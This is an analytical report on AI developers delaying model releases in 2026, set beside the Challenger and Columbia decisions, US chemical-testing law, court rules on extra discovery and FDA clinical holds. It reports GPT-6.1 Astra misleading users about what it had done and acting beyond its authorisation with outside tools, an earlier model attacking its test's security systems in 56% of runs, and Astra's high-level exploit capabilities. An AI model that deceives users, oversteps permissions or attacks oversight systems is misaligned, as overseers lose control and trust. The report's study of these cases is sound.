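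Mint finds Anthropic's warning about Mythos credible, partly because Apple, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike joined Project Glasswing. Google joined too, but its support is weaker evidence because it is an investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor. Suspicion is still reasonable when a company announces that its own product is too powerful to sell. Mint points out that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to gain from the impression they made. OpenAI made a similar announcement about GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and released the model later that year without any catastrophe.

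### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Its internal evaluations had raised the possibility but were inconclusive. The company promised more testing and tighter security before any release, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

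This is the clearest public case of a hold that resolved an open question. On 1 September, after 25 days, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Those 25 days are only slightly longer than the three weeks the evaluator wants.

In the extra testing, OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were public, so it might have learned the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used much less text. It also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

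Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

The second set of tasks matters most for the evaluator's argument. A company that stopped at the first result would have known only that Astra did well on problems it might have seen before. Someone had to ask what the first test couldn't show and then take the time to build a better one. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, but its published examples cover only a few, so the company seems to have chosen caution while some doubt remained.

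OpenAI used the same weeks to strengthen its safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in at Hugging Face that July. The test gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, although they mostly concern misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew to look for.

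OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes considerable costs and delays to research, and new monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how late the release was, because the company hadn't announced a date.

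The answer was the bad one, but OpenAI released the model anyway because it had concluded that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough. The rollout began on 3 September. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. The hold therefore determined the conditions of the release. If OpenAI had skipped it and released Astra with the protections of an ordinary model, attackers might have had the same abilities from the first day.

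The evaluator can't simply claim the same treatment. OpenAI had already defined Critical and specified what would follow from it, so people inside the company could argue about whether Astra had crossed that threshold without first arguing that it mattered. OpenAI has set no threshold for long-range autonomy, so she would have to argue both where one should be and that the model may have crossed it. But OpenAI has warned customers that Astra's safety monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. The product lead could offer such monitoring as a substitute for her long runs, and she could ask whether it still works on the third day of a run.

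### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, before the end of September. The Wall Street Journal's report, quoted by thezvi, gives two reasons from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. First, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Second, it was worse at staying within its authorisation. It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

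Researchers inside the company had raised these concerns during testing, and this time they had measurements. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. That persistence may well have contributed to the unauthorised behaviour, since an agent that doesn't give up easily may also keep trying when it meets a restriction.

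GPT-6.1 Astra was held back because it did worse than the model already on sale. Nobody had to show that it would seriously hurt anyone. This standard is convenient because an evaluator can run both models through the same tests, and a launch team has trouble explaining why customers should get a less honest replacement. The decision was probably also easier because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers still had a recent model without the upgrade. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the decision was the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

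Reports differ on whether this was a hold. Beaumont calls it a delay, while the Journal reports that OpenAI scrapped the release. Both descriptions fit the company's plan to abandon this version and put the same underlying model through more reinforcement learning, presumably to fix the two faults that testers found.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests, which is close to what the evaluator wants. He also thinks decisions like this one shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

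Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and finds it peculiar that anyone debates the question. He adds that OpenAI's published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. That gap hardly affected OpenAI's decision, since the company had found the fault and could decline to ship the model. But without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was slightly or alarmingly worse than its predecessor, so they can't judge how strict the company's standard is.

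### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development and new laws, and presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps. These included a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to help build the next one, and two longer delays that several headlines reported as one.

In the first case, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision.

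In the second delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models it had already built because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, weren't good enough for models that capable. The pause has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers improve. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

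Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the release pause but gives its length as six weeks, so readers could easily conclude that a finished model would arrive in January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the release pause in its headline and mentions the training delay as a further step. The Associated Press report on WPXI covers only the training delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes the release pause from the training delay and notes that smaller-scale research will continue during the training delay.

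The two delays are precedents for different decisions, with different downsides. The release pause shows that Anthropic will hold back a model when a safeguard falls short of its standard, while the training delay shows that it will postpone a project to work on security. At least as Amodei describes them, neither delay came from a request to investigate something unknown about a model.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* is the most detailed account of what Anthropic is doing with the extra weeks. The company is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number means little unless we know how many of the issues were serious.

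Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog also found that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, listed a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A month later, when its shares were trading, Anthropic presented the same delay as evidence of responsibility.

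Tech Trenches admits that the prospectus also gives reason to believe Anthropic, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. The blog's author therefore believes that Anthropic did move something. Still, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on an employee knowing what the schedule would otherwise have been and being willing to speak.

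Even a real delay may do little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model understates the effect a little. His estimate is a fair objection to presenting the delay as a slowdown, but Anthropic's stated reason was mainly to improve its security and alignment, and six weeks could be enough to make a difference there.

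Outsiders can check slightly more about the release pause, since they can see which models a company puts on sale. Anthropic released new versions of Mythos and another model, Fable, on 9 November, which casts some doubt on Amodei's statement that it had "recently" paused the release of new frontier models. The statement could still be true if the pause began afterwards or covers only newer models, but the passage includes no dates or model names. During the Mythos hold, by contrast, Apple and Google knew a finished model existed because they had access to it.

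Evaluators inside the company could in principle settle some of these doubts. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that this access, like OpenAI's, falls short of that description, partly because fuller access might expose valuable trade secrets to outsiders. To confirm a delay, an evaluator would need both the old and new schedules and permission to publish what they showed.

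### What the decisions had in common

| Case | Who raised the doubt, and on what evidence | Decision | Length of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers, on their impressions | Launch, then withdrawal | None |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic, on strong hacking ability and unfinished safeguards | Access for selected partners only | About four months, by Anthropic's count |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on evaluations that couldn't rule out the Critical level | More testing and safeguards, then a limited release | Just under four weeks from the announcement |
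| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's researchers, on worse results than its predecessor's | No release of this version | Indefinite |
| Anthropic's newer models | Anthropic, on misuse classifiers below its standard | Pause in general release | Until the classifiers improve |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic, on its need for better security and alignment | Later pretraining | At least six weeks |

Each time a developer held a model back, the people who wanted to wait could point to a test result or to a safeguard that wasn't ready. They didn't need proof that the model would cause a disaster. OpenAI acted on a possibility in August and on a comparison with an older model in September. Even the open question about Astra began with evaluations that put the model close to a threshold OpenAI had already set. No company in these cases waited only because its test plan had left out a common way of using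 the model.

The evaluator would therefore do well to spend her five days getting a result, however small. She could start a few dozen long runs of the new model at once and give the previous model the same tasks. If the new model oversteps its permissions on the second day and the old one doesn't, she'll be in much the same position as the researchers who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. If both behave well, she'll have learned something about common failures but very little about rare ones, and the launch will probably go ahead.

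The GPT-4o testers are still the closest example of people with a doubt but no measurement to support it, and their doubt didn't stop the launch. OpenAI has since promised that such a doubt can block a launch, but its delays in 2026 don't show whether it keeps that promise, because each was based on more than an impression.

The developer made the decision in every case, and no government ordered any of these holds. Most of the doubts came from people who worked for the developer. This may be partly because outsiders can hardly object to a fault in a model they haven't yet used.

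### The doubts that nobody hears about

These cases are not a reliable guide to how often doubts turn out to be right. The GPT-4o testers' doubts are well known because users noticed the fault within days and OpenAI then published a review. If testers had felt the same unease about another update and nothing had gone wrong, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention it.

A tester's warning can be informative even if most such warnings are false alarms. Suppose a company launches a hundred models and updates, and before twenty of those launches a tester tells a manager that something feels off. The manager goes ahead every time, and two of the twenty turn out badly. The public hears about those two and concludes that managers ignore good warnings, although the other eighteen warnings came to nothing. A manager who remembers the eighteen may conclude that testers worry too much, but he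 could be wrong as well. If two of the eighty launches without a warning also went badly, the failure rate was 10% after a warning and 2.5% without one, so a launch was four times as likely to go badly after a warning.

Nobody outside the companies has these figures, and the public record of holds is also incomplete. Google's delay of Deep Think got a single line in a newsletter. Anthropic disclosed in October, when Amodei was defending the company against a critic, that it had had Mythos-class models since February. It first reported its training delay in a document for investors. Companies usually have some reason for announcing a delay when they do, and they have little reason to announce a hold that only confirmed that a model was fine. The companies could calculate from their own records how often such doubts were justified, provided that someone wrote down every request for more time,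 including those a manager turned down informally.

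## What happens when the people who want more evidence must first show the danger?

The public record of people asking for more time or more tests is much fuller in spaceflight, chemical regulation and the American courts than in AI development. In all three fields, the people asking have sometimes had to justify their request. Some had to show that the danger they wanted to investigate existed, while others only had to give a good reason to investigate it.

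### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that NASA was likely to launch Challenger in freezing weather the next morning. They worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between a rocket's segments. A cold ring is harder and might take too long to seal the joint after ignition. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

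The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces the testimony of most of the people involved. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA that on the coldest earlier launch, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C), gas had got past the first ring in both boosters and turned the grease behind it jet black. They had no experience with colder launches, and the forecast for launch time was 26°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, therefore recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

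Someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He couldn't, and said he had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings spring back. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F, which suggested that temperature made no difference. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware himself and that the damage from the colder flight was much worse. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but added that he wouldn't launch against it.

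Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said that with a 53°F limit, the shuttle might not fly until April. The product lead's complaint that someone could ask for three more weeks about any model is similar. Mulloy had a point that a permanent rule could cause long delays, but the engineers needed only one delay. That afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later on launch day.

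Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the call to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend a launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

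Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that the company had come back describing its temperature data as inconclusive. Thiokol had treated the same uncertainty as a reason to wait at nine o'clock that evening, but by eleven it was treating it as a reason to launch. No new test results had arrived, although the managers had given more weight to earlier tests in which damaged rings still sealed.

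Lund explained the change most clearly. In all his earlier dealings with NASA, he had defended Thiokol's claim that it was ready to fly. That night he was trying to prove the opposite, and he said "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He didn't notice the switch until days later. Boisjoly described the meeting the same way.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that this proof was impossible. Five of the seals had held, so any proof that the cold would make every seal fail would have been wrong. The engineers had good grounds for believing that the cold made a failure more likely, but they thought they had to prove a stronger claim.

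### What the engineers' own records could have shown

In 1989, three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, examined what NASA and Thiokol could have learned from 23 launches before the Challenger accident. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of O-ring damage changed with temperature, and found strong evidence that cold increased the risk of damage. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger was launched, and at least 2% at 60°F.

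The University of Waterloo uses the introduction to their article in a course note as an example of what can go wrong when people judge a trend from only part of the data. On the call, the argument about temperature had relied on flights with O-ring damage. Since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature didn't seem to explain it. The pattern appears only when the flights without damage are also counted, because most of the warm flights had no damage, while the few cold ones all had some.

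So the engineers didn't need months of new experiments to make their case. With one more day, they might have found the pattern in their own files, and the weather might have improved. But the statisticians already knew which variable to study, whereas someone at Thiokol would have had to think of the right comparison. The 13% estimate is also uncertain because it depends on extending a trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight.

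Even if the engineers had presented this analysis that night, they would not have shown that the launch was more likely than not to end in disaster, because it put the chance of catastrophe from this danger at 13%. Yet it is hard to believe that anyone at NASA would knowingly have accepted a one-in-eight chance of killing the crew when a short delay might have cut the risk to a fraction of that. The managers needed to compare launching with waiting, which they could not do by asking whether the engineers had proved that the rocket would fail.

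### Pressure or ordinary procedure?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to please a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this kind of explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses at length. In her account, nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. NASA's engineers expected each other to defend recommendations with numbers and to face hostile questions. They had also accepted O-ring damage so many times, always after a proper technical review, that it had come to seem normal. An argument without numbers looked weak that night, even by the Thiokol engineers' own standards.

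Several witnesses' testimony supports her. Hardy said the discussion was much like those on many earlier flight issues. Mason said that NASA's sharp remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on the O-rings for six flights in a row, as the procedures allowed him to do.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers came to accept O-ring damage before the earlier Challenger disaster. The design did not allow for such damage, but when engineers first found it, they analysed it and decided the shuttle could tolerate it, and the shuttle flew again. After that, they treated similar damage as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted, and slightly worse damage became easier to accept. NASA's reviewers made these decisions one flight at a time, and each seemed reasonable.

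Lund and Boisjoly's testimony is harder to fit into Vaughan's account, because both men said the usual burden of proof was reversed that night. Still, both accounts can be largely right. NASA normally demanded numbers from the people who wanted to fly. When managers demanded them from people who wanted to wait, a habit that had protected crews put this one at risk, which could happen without anyone intending it. A company that relies on its managers' good character to prevent such a reversal is therefore taking a risk, because decent people following their usual routine may not notice it.

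Thiokol's objections also never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. Mulloy regarded the matter as settled at his level and didn't mention it to the shuttle programme's manager when they spoke that night. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission they hadn't known about the objections. The launch director said they wouldn't have launched below 53°F if they had known.

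The Commission's own criticism of a reversed burden of proof concerns a different problem that morning, ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), couldn't predict where the ice would go when the engines fired, and told NASA that it couldn't assure a safe flight. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice wouldn't hit the orbiter, and they recommended launching. The Commission thought NASA appeared to be making Rockwell prove that a launch was unsafe, and called the decision to go ahead questionable.

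The ice did not cause the accident, but the Commission still criticised the decision to launch. It judged the managers on what they knew beforehand, which is also the fair way to judge a request for more testing. It also criticised Rockwell for hedging its position so much that NASA's manager didn't hear it as a recommendation against launching. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, never said "no-go". He said only that he couldn't prove the launch was safe, which would have been enough to stop most launches.

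### The pictures of Columbia that NASA didn't request

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and struck the left wing. The foam was up to 27 inches long, according to NASA (2011). Engineers reviewing the film had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. No camera caught a clear view of the impact. One lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained, and a third showed only the top of the wing.

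The engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle's wing while it was in orbit. They approached Wayne Hale, an official who had the necessary security clearance and knew how to request images from the military. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. Managers declined to obtain any pictures. On the second day of the flight, before the engineers had begun their analysis, managers had already recorded their belief that the strike did not threaten safety.

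The engineers fell back on Crater, a computer model that estimated how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. It predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests. But those tests had used pieces of no more than three cubic inches. The foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much, and nobody knew whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece that large.

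An AI company makes a similar mistake if it treats a model's pass on four-hour tests as evidence about how the model will behave in three-day runs, even if the tests are reliable for runs of up to four hours.

Some parts of the shuttle's underside were more vulnerable than others, so the engineers needed to know exactly where the foam had hit. Pictures could have shown this. But managers wanted evidence that the shuttle was in danger before they would ask for pictures, and the engineers couldn't provide that evidence without the pictures. The foam had broken through the protective front edge of the wing. On 1 February, as Columbia came back into the atmosphere, hot air entered the hole and melted the wing's structure, and the seven astronauts died.

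It is less certain that pictures would have saved the crew. NASA engineers who studied the question afterwards thought a second shuttle might have rescued them if people on the ground had learned of the damage early enough and nothing else had gone wrong. But even a modest chance of rescue would have justified taking the pictures, which would have been a small burden compared with postponing a launch.

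### A chemical that "may" be dangerous

The US Congress anticipated this problem when it passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical only if it found that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, but it could order manufacturers to test a chemical after finding only that it "may present" such a risk. A House committee explained that requiring a finding of actual risk before testing "would defeat the purpose of the section", because if the EPA already knew of the risk, it should be regulating the chemical.

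It was still unclear how strong a suspicion had to be. The best-known answer came from a dispute over 2-ethylhexanoic acid, or EHA, a colourless liquid that manufacturers convert into other chemicals. Studies suggested that EHA harmed the livers of test animals and caused malformations in their young, and that similar chemicals caused cancer. About 400 workers made or handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. The EPA thought some of them might get it on their skin, and in 1986 it ordered tests.

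Manufacturers replied that the workers wore gloves. They commissioned a survey of glove use and submitted a study of how well gloves kept the chemical out. They also argued that the EPA should have to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not before it could order a test. If the court had agreed, the agency would have had to establish a probable risk before it could require the testing needed to assess that risk.

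In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (Wald, 1988), the court held that the agency needed a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people were exposed to the chemical and that it was toxic enough at that exposure to pose an unreasonable risk. The agency could infer exposure from the way workers handled the chemical, without direct evidence of contact. It had to rebut the industry's evidence only if that evidence made exposure merely speculative. Even rare spills could be enough, because a single dose might harm a developing fetus.

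Wald held that the EPA still couldn't order expensive tests on a hunch and had to identify facts to support its suspicion. She quoted another appeals court, which had decided a case about a group of fluorine compounds eight months earlier. That court described the agency's task as demonstrating "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the evidence was too thin to justify regulating the compounds but gave enough cause for concern to justify testing them.

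The evaluator could meet a standard like this. She can easily show the equivalent of exposure, because customers will run the model for days. For the equivalent of toxicity, she could point to related models, as the EPA did with related chemicals. OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorisation, which gives some reason to check a similar agent over longer runs. She would still have no evidence that her own company's model has the same problem.

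The Act also let the EPA order tests of a chemical without suspecting it was harmful, if companies produced it in substantial quantities and either large amounts entered the environment or many people came into contact with it. In 1990 a court generally upheld a test rule for the solvent cumene on this basis, but rejected the agency's finding that cumene would reach rivers and lakes, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990). An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and test any use that becomes common enough, even if nobody has a particular reason to worry about it.

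### Why the EPA tested so few chemicals

The legal standard for ordering tests was low, but the EPA ordered very few. Government auditors found in 2005 that the agency had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

Much of the trouble came from the procedure. For each chemical, the EPA had to propose a rule, collect comments, answer them, publish a final rule and then defend it in court against companies with good reason to resist. Government scientists first recommended EHA for testing in May 1984, and the last results reached the EPA in June 1988. Environmental Law Reporter (1987) describes another case, in which the agency proposed tests of a chemical in 1983 and took three years to issue its final order. The EPA estimated that the tests would cost the manufacturers between $1.9 million and $2.8 million, and the manufacturers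 sued. At the hearing, an EPA lawyer mentioned new evidence that people were exposed to the chemical, and the court sent the case back for the agency to examine that evidence. GAO reported that by the early 1980s the EPA had begun seeking voluntary agreements with industry instead of formal rules where it could.

So people can fail to meet even a low burden of proof if meeting it takes years of work. The evaluator has only five days. A low standard of evidence won't help her much if her company requires a long memo, three levels of approval and a reply to every objection before it will consider extra tests.

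In 2016, Congress allowed the EPA to order tests when it needs information to assess a chemical's risk, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. The EPA still has to publish a statement explaining why it needs the new information and how it used what was already available. Congress also required companies to wait for the EPA's decision before making a new chemical, whereas previously they could start if the EPA didn't object in time.

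The European Union had gone further in 2007 with a regulation called REACH. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year generally has to register it and supply safety data, with more data required for larger quantities. This principle, "no data, no market", applies even if nobody suspects the chemical is harmful. REACH resembles the rules for medicines in this respect, although companies don't usually need a regulator's approval before they sell an ordinary chemical.

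The European Commission estimated in 2003 that this would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion in direct costs over eleven years. It was also slow, since companies could keep selling chemicals already on the market while they prepared their files, and the last registration deadline was in 2018. Checks kept finding files with missing or inadequate safety data, and in 2020 the EU raised the share of files that its chemicals agency must check from 5% to 20%.

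The European system did solve the American problem of getting anyone to produce data. But a company that can't sell without submitting a file has a stronger reason to submit one than to make it good, so regulators have to spend their time finding out what the files leave out. An AI developer that required a safety report before every release would probably have the same problem. A report on the four-hour tests could be complete and accurate without covering what happens on the third day.

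### Asking a judge for more time

American civil courts have a rule for people who need more evidence before a decision. A party to a lawsuit can ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides the case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Sometimes the other side can't yet show a dispute because it hasn't had the chance to question witnesses or obtain documents. Under Rule 56(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it can explain in a sworn statement why it can't yet present the facts it needs, and the judge may then postpone the decision, deny summary judgment or allow time to gather evidence.

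*Convertino v. US Department of Justice* (2012) is a good example of a successful request for more time to gather evidence. In 2004 a Detroit newspaper reported that the Justice Department was investigating the conduct of Richard Convertino, a former federal prosecutor. He sued the department for leaking private information about him. To win, he had to show that someone in the department had leaked it deliberately, but he didn't know who the source was and the reporter refused to tell him. The trial judge declined to wait any longer and ruled for the department, but an appeals court reversed that decision.

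The appeals court reversed that decision. It asked which facts a party making a request like Convertino's hopes to find and why they matter to the case, why the party couldn't produce them already, and whether further inquiry could uncover them. Convertino had an answer to each question. He needed the source's name to show that the leak was deliberate. He had pursued it for years, but the reporter wouldn't talk. And the newspaper might have documents that would identify the source.

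He didn't have to show who had leaked the information, or even that he would probably find out. He never did find out, and another appeals court decided in 2015 that the reporter was entitled to refuse to answer, but that doesn't mean the extra time was a mistake.

The same appeals court had refused a request for more time in *Strang v. US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1989). Strang was suing a federal agency under the same privacy law, and the agency had submitted sworn statements in its defence. She wrote little more than that further inquiry would be invaluable and would let her test and elaborate on those statements. She gave no reason to doubt them and didn't specify what she expected to learn. The court found her plan too vague to justify a delay.

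Like Convertino, Strang wanted time to question people who knew more than she did, and she might have found something. But her statement was so general that any losing party could have written it about any case, and a court that accepted it would have to postpone nearly every judgment. Convertino's request showed that he had worked out what was missing from his own case. Requiring requests to be that specific is a fair answer to the product lead's worry that there will always be a reason to ask for three more weeks.

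### A finding or a reason to look

The evaluator could reasonably request two hundred runs of one to three days to measure how often the model exceeds its permissions. She would explain that no planned test lasted longer than four hours, and that if she finds a serious problem, the company should limit session length or change the model before release. She should also admit that two hundred runs would probably miss a very rare failure.

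None of this requires her to predict the result. If the company asked her to show that the model will exceed its permissions, she would be in Lund's position.

Some good warnings would fail even the easier standard. The GPT-4o testers, who had only an impression that something was off, couldn't have named the facts they were looking for. A company could give such testers a day or two to turn an impression into a question before it decides whether to delay the release. This might also have helped Boisjoly, who had noticed something real in the damaged joints but needed time, and perhaps a statistician, to show what it meant.

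The evaluator's case for waiting is weaker than Boisjoly's. Thiokol's engineers could explain physically why cold would weaken a seal, and they had a record of earlier flights with the same design. The evaluator has no comparable explanation of why a model would begin to ignore its permissions on the third day, and a new model has no history of its own. NASA also couldn't call back a shuttle after the boosters had lit, whereas a company can restrict or withdraw a model, though this won't undo what the model has already done.

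The chemical rules are even less of a precedent for delay, because manufacturers could keep selling a chemical while they tested it. The "more-than-theoretical" standard was low partly because meeting it only required manufacturers to pay for tests. An evaluator who uses that standard to justify a three-week hold is asking for more than the EPA got. The standard fits better if the company releases the model with a four-hour limit and runs the long tests in the meantime. Chemicals also stay the same for decades, so test results are still useful after four years, but most developers would have retired an AI model by then.

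An evaluator who wants more time for testing has to persuade executives who want to launch. In court, a judge with no stake in the outcome decides whether to wait for more evidence. That evidence also usually exists already, in someone's files or memory, whereas the evaluator has to create it by running the model.

Judges also expect the party that wants more time to have used the time it already had. The product lead could reasonably ask why the evaluator didn't object to the four-hour limit when the company wrote its test plan. In a lawsuit, a judge might deny the evaluator's request if she had no good answer. That is fair in a lawsuit, because the party that delayed bears the loss. But if the company refuses the long runs because she asked too late, the risk falls on its customers, who had no part in writing the test plan.

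## How do drug regulators share the burden between maker and reviewer?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a new drug before the company developing it tests it on people and again before the company sells it. At either point, an FDA reviewer may want more evidence than the company has. By law, a reviewer who wants to stop a first trial has to give a reason. When the company wants to sell the drug, the burden moves to the company, which has to prove that the drug works.

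The FDA has decided on drug approvals for decades, and critics accuse it of approving some drugs too quickly and others too slowly. Researchers can therefore study what happens after rushed reviews and what patients lose during slow ones, which nobody can yet do for AI releases.

### A first trial can start unless the FDA objects

Before giving a new drug to people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. According to the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives this application unless the FDA imposes a *clinical hold*, an order to delay or suspend a trial.

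The FDA can put a first trial on hold only if it finds one of a few specific faults. For example, the trial might expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or the doctors running it might be unqualified. The FDA can't order a hold merely because it wants to know more, but it can if the application doesn't contain enough of the required information to assess the risk. In later and larger trials, it can also order a hold if the plan is clearly too weak to achieve its stated aims.

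Missing information is the ground for refusing a drug that would help the evaluator. A reviewer who relies on it needs no sign that the drug is dangerous, but she must show that the company hasn't supplied enough of what the rules require from every applicant. The evaluator has no such list of requirements. If her company required every test plan to cover sessions as long as customers will run, she could say that this one didn't, without first arguing that the third day of a session might be different.

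FDA officials must normally try to resolve a problem with the company before they order a hold, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. The FDA said in older guidance that this works for most potential holds, particularly when the concern is poor monitoring of patients. The agency still issues hundreds of hold letters every year, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). It must briefly explain each hold when ordering it and send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply.

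A hold also changes what happens when the FDA doesn't reply. Before a hold, the company can start if it hears nothing for 30 days. Once a hold is in place, the company has to wait for the FDA's permission, even if the agency misses its own deadline for replying. The reviewer has to object first, but once she has given a valid reason, the default is to wait. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group's objection to a release doesn't make waiting the default, because the company's leaders can decide without the group.

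The FDA can also order a partial hold, which stops some trials and lets others proceed. Releasing the evaluator's model with a four-hour limit would be similar.

### To sell a drug, the company has to prove that it works

Until 1962, a company could begin selling a new drug 60 days after submitting evidence of its safety, unless the FDA objected. The start of a trial works in much the same way today.

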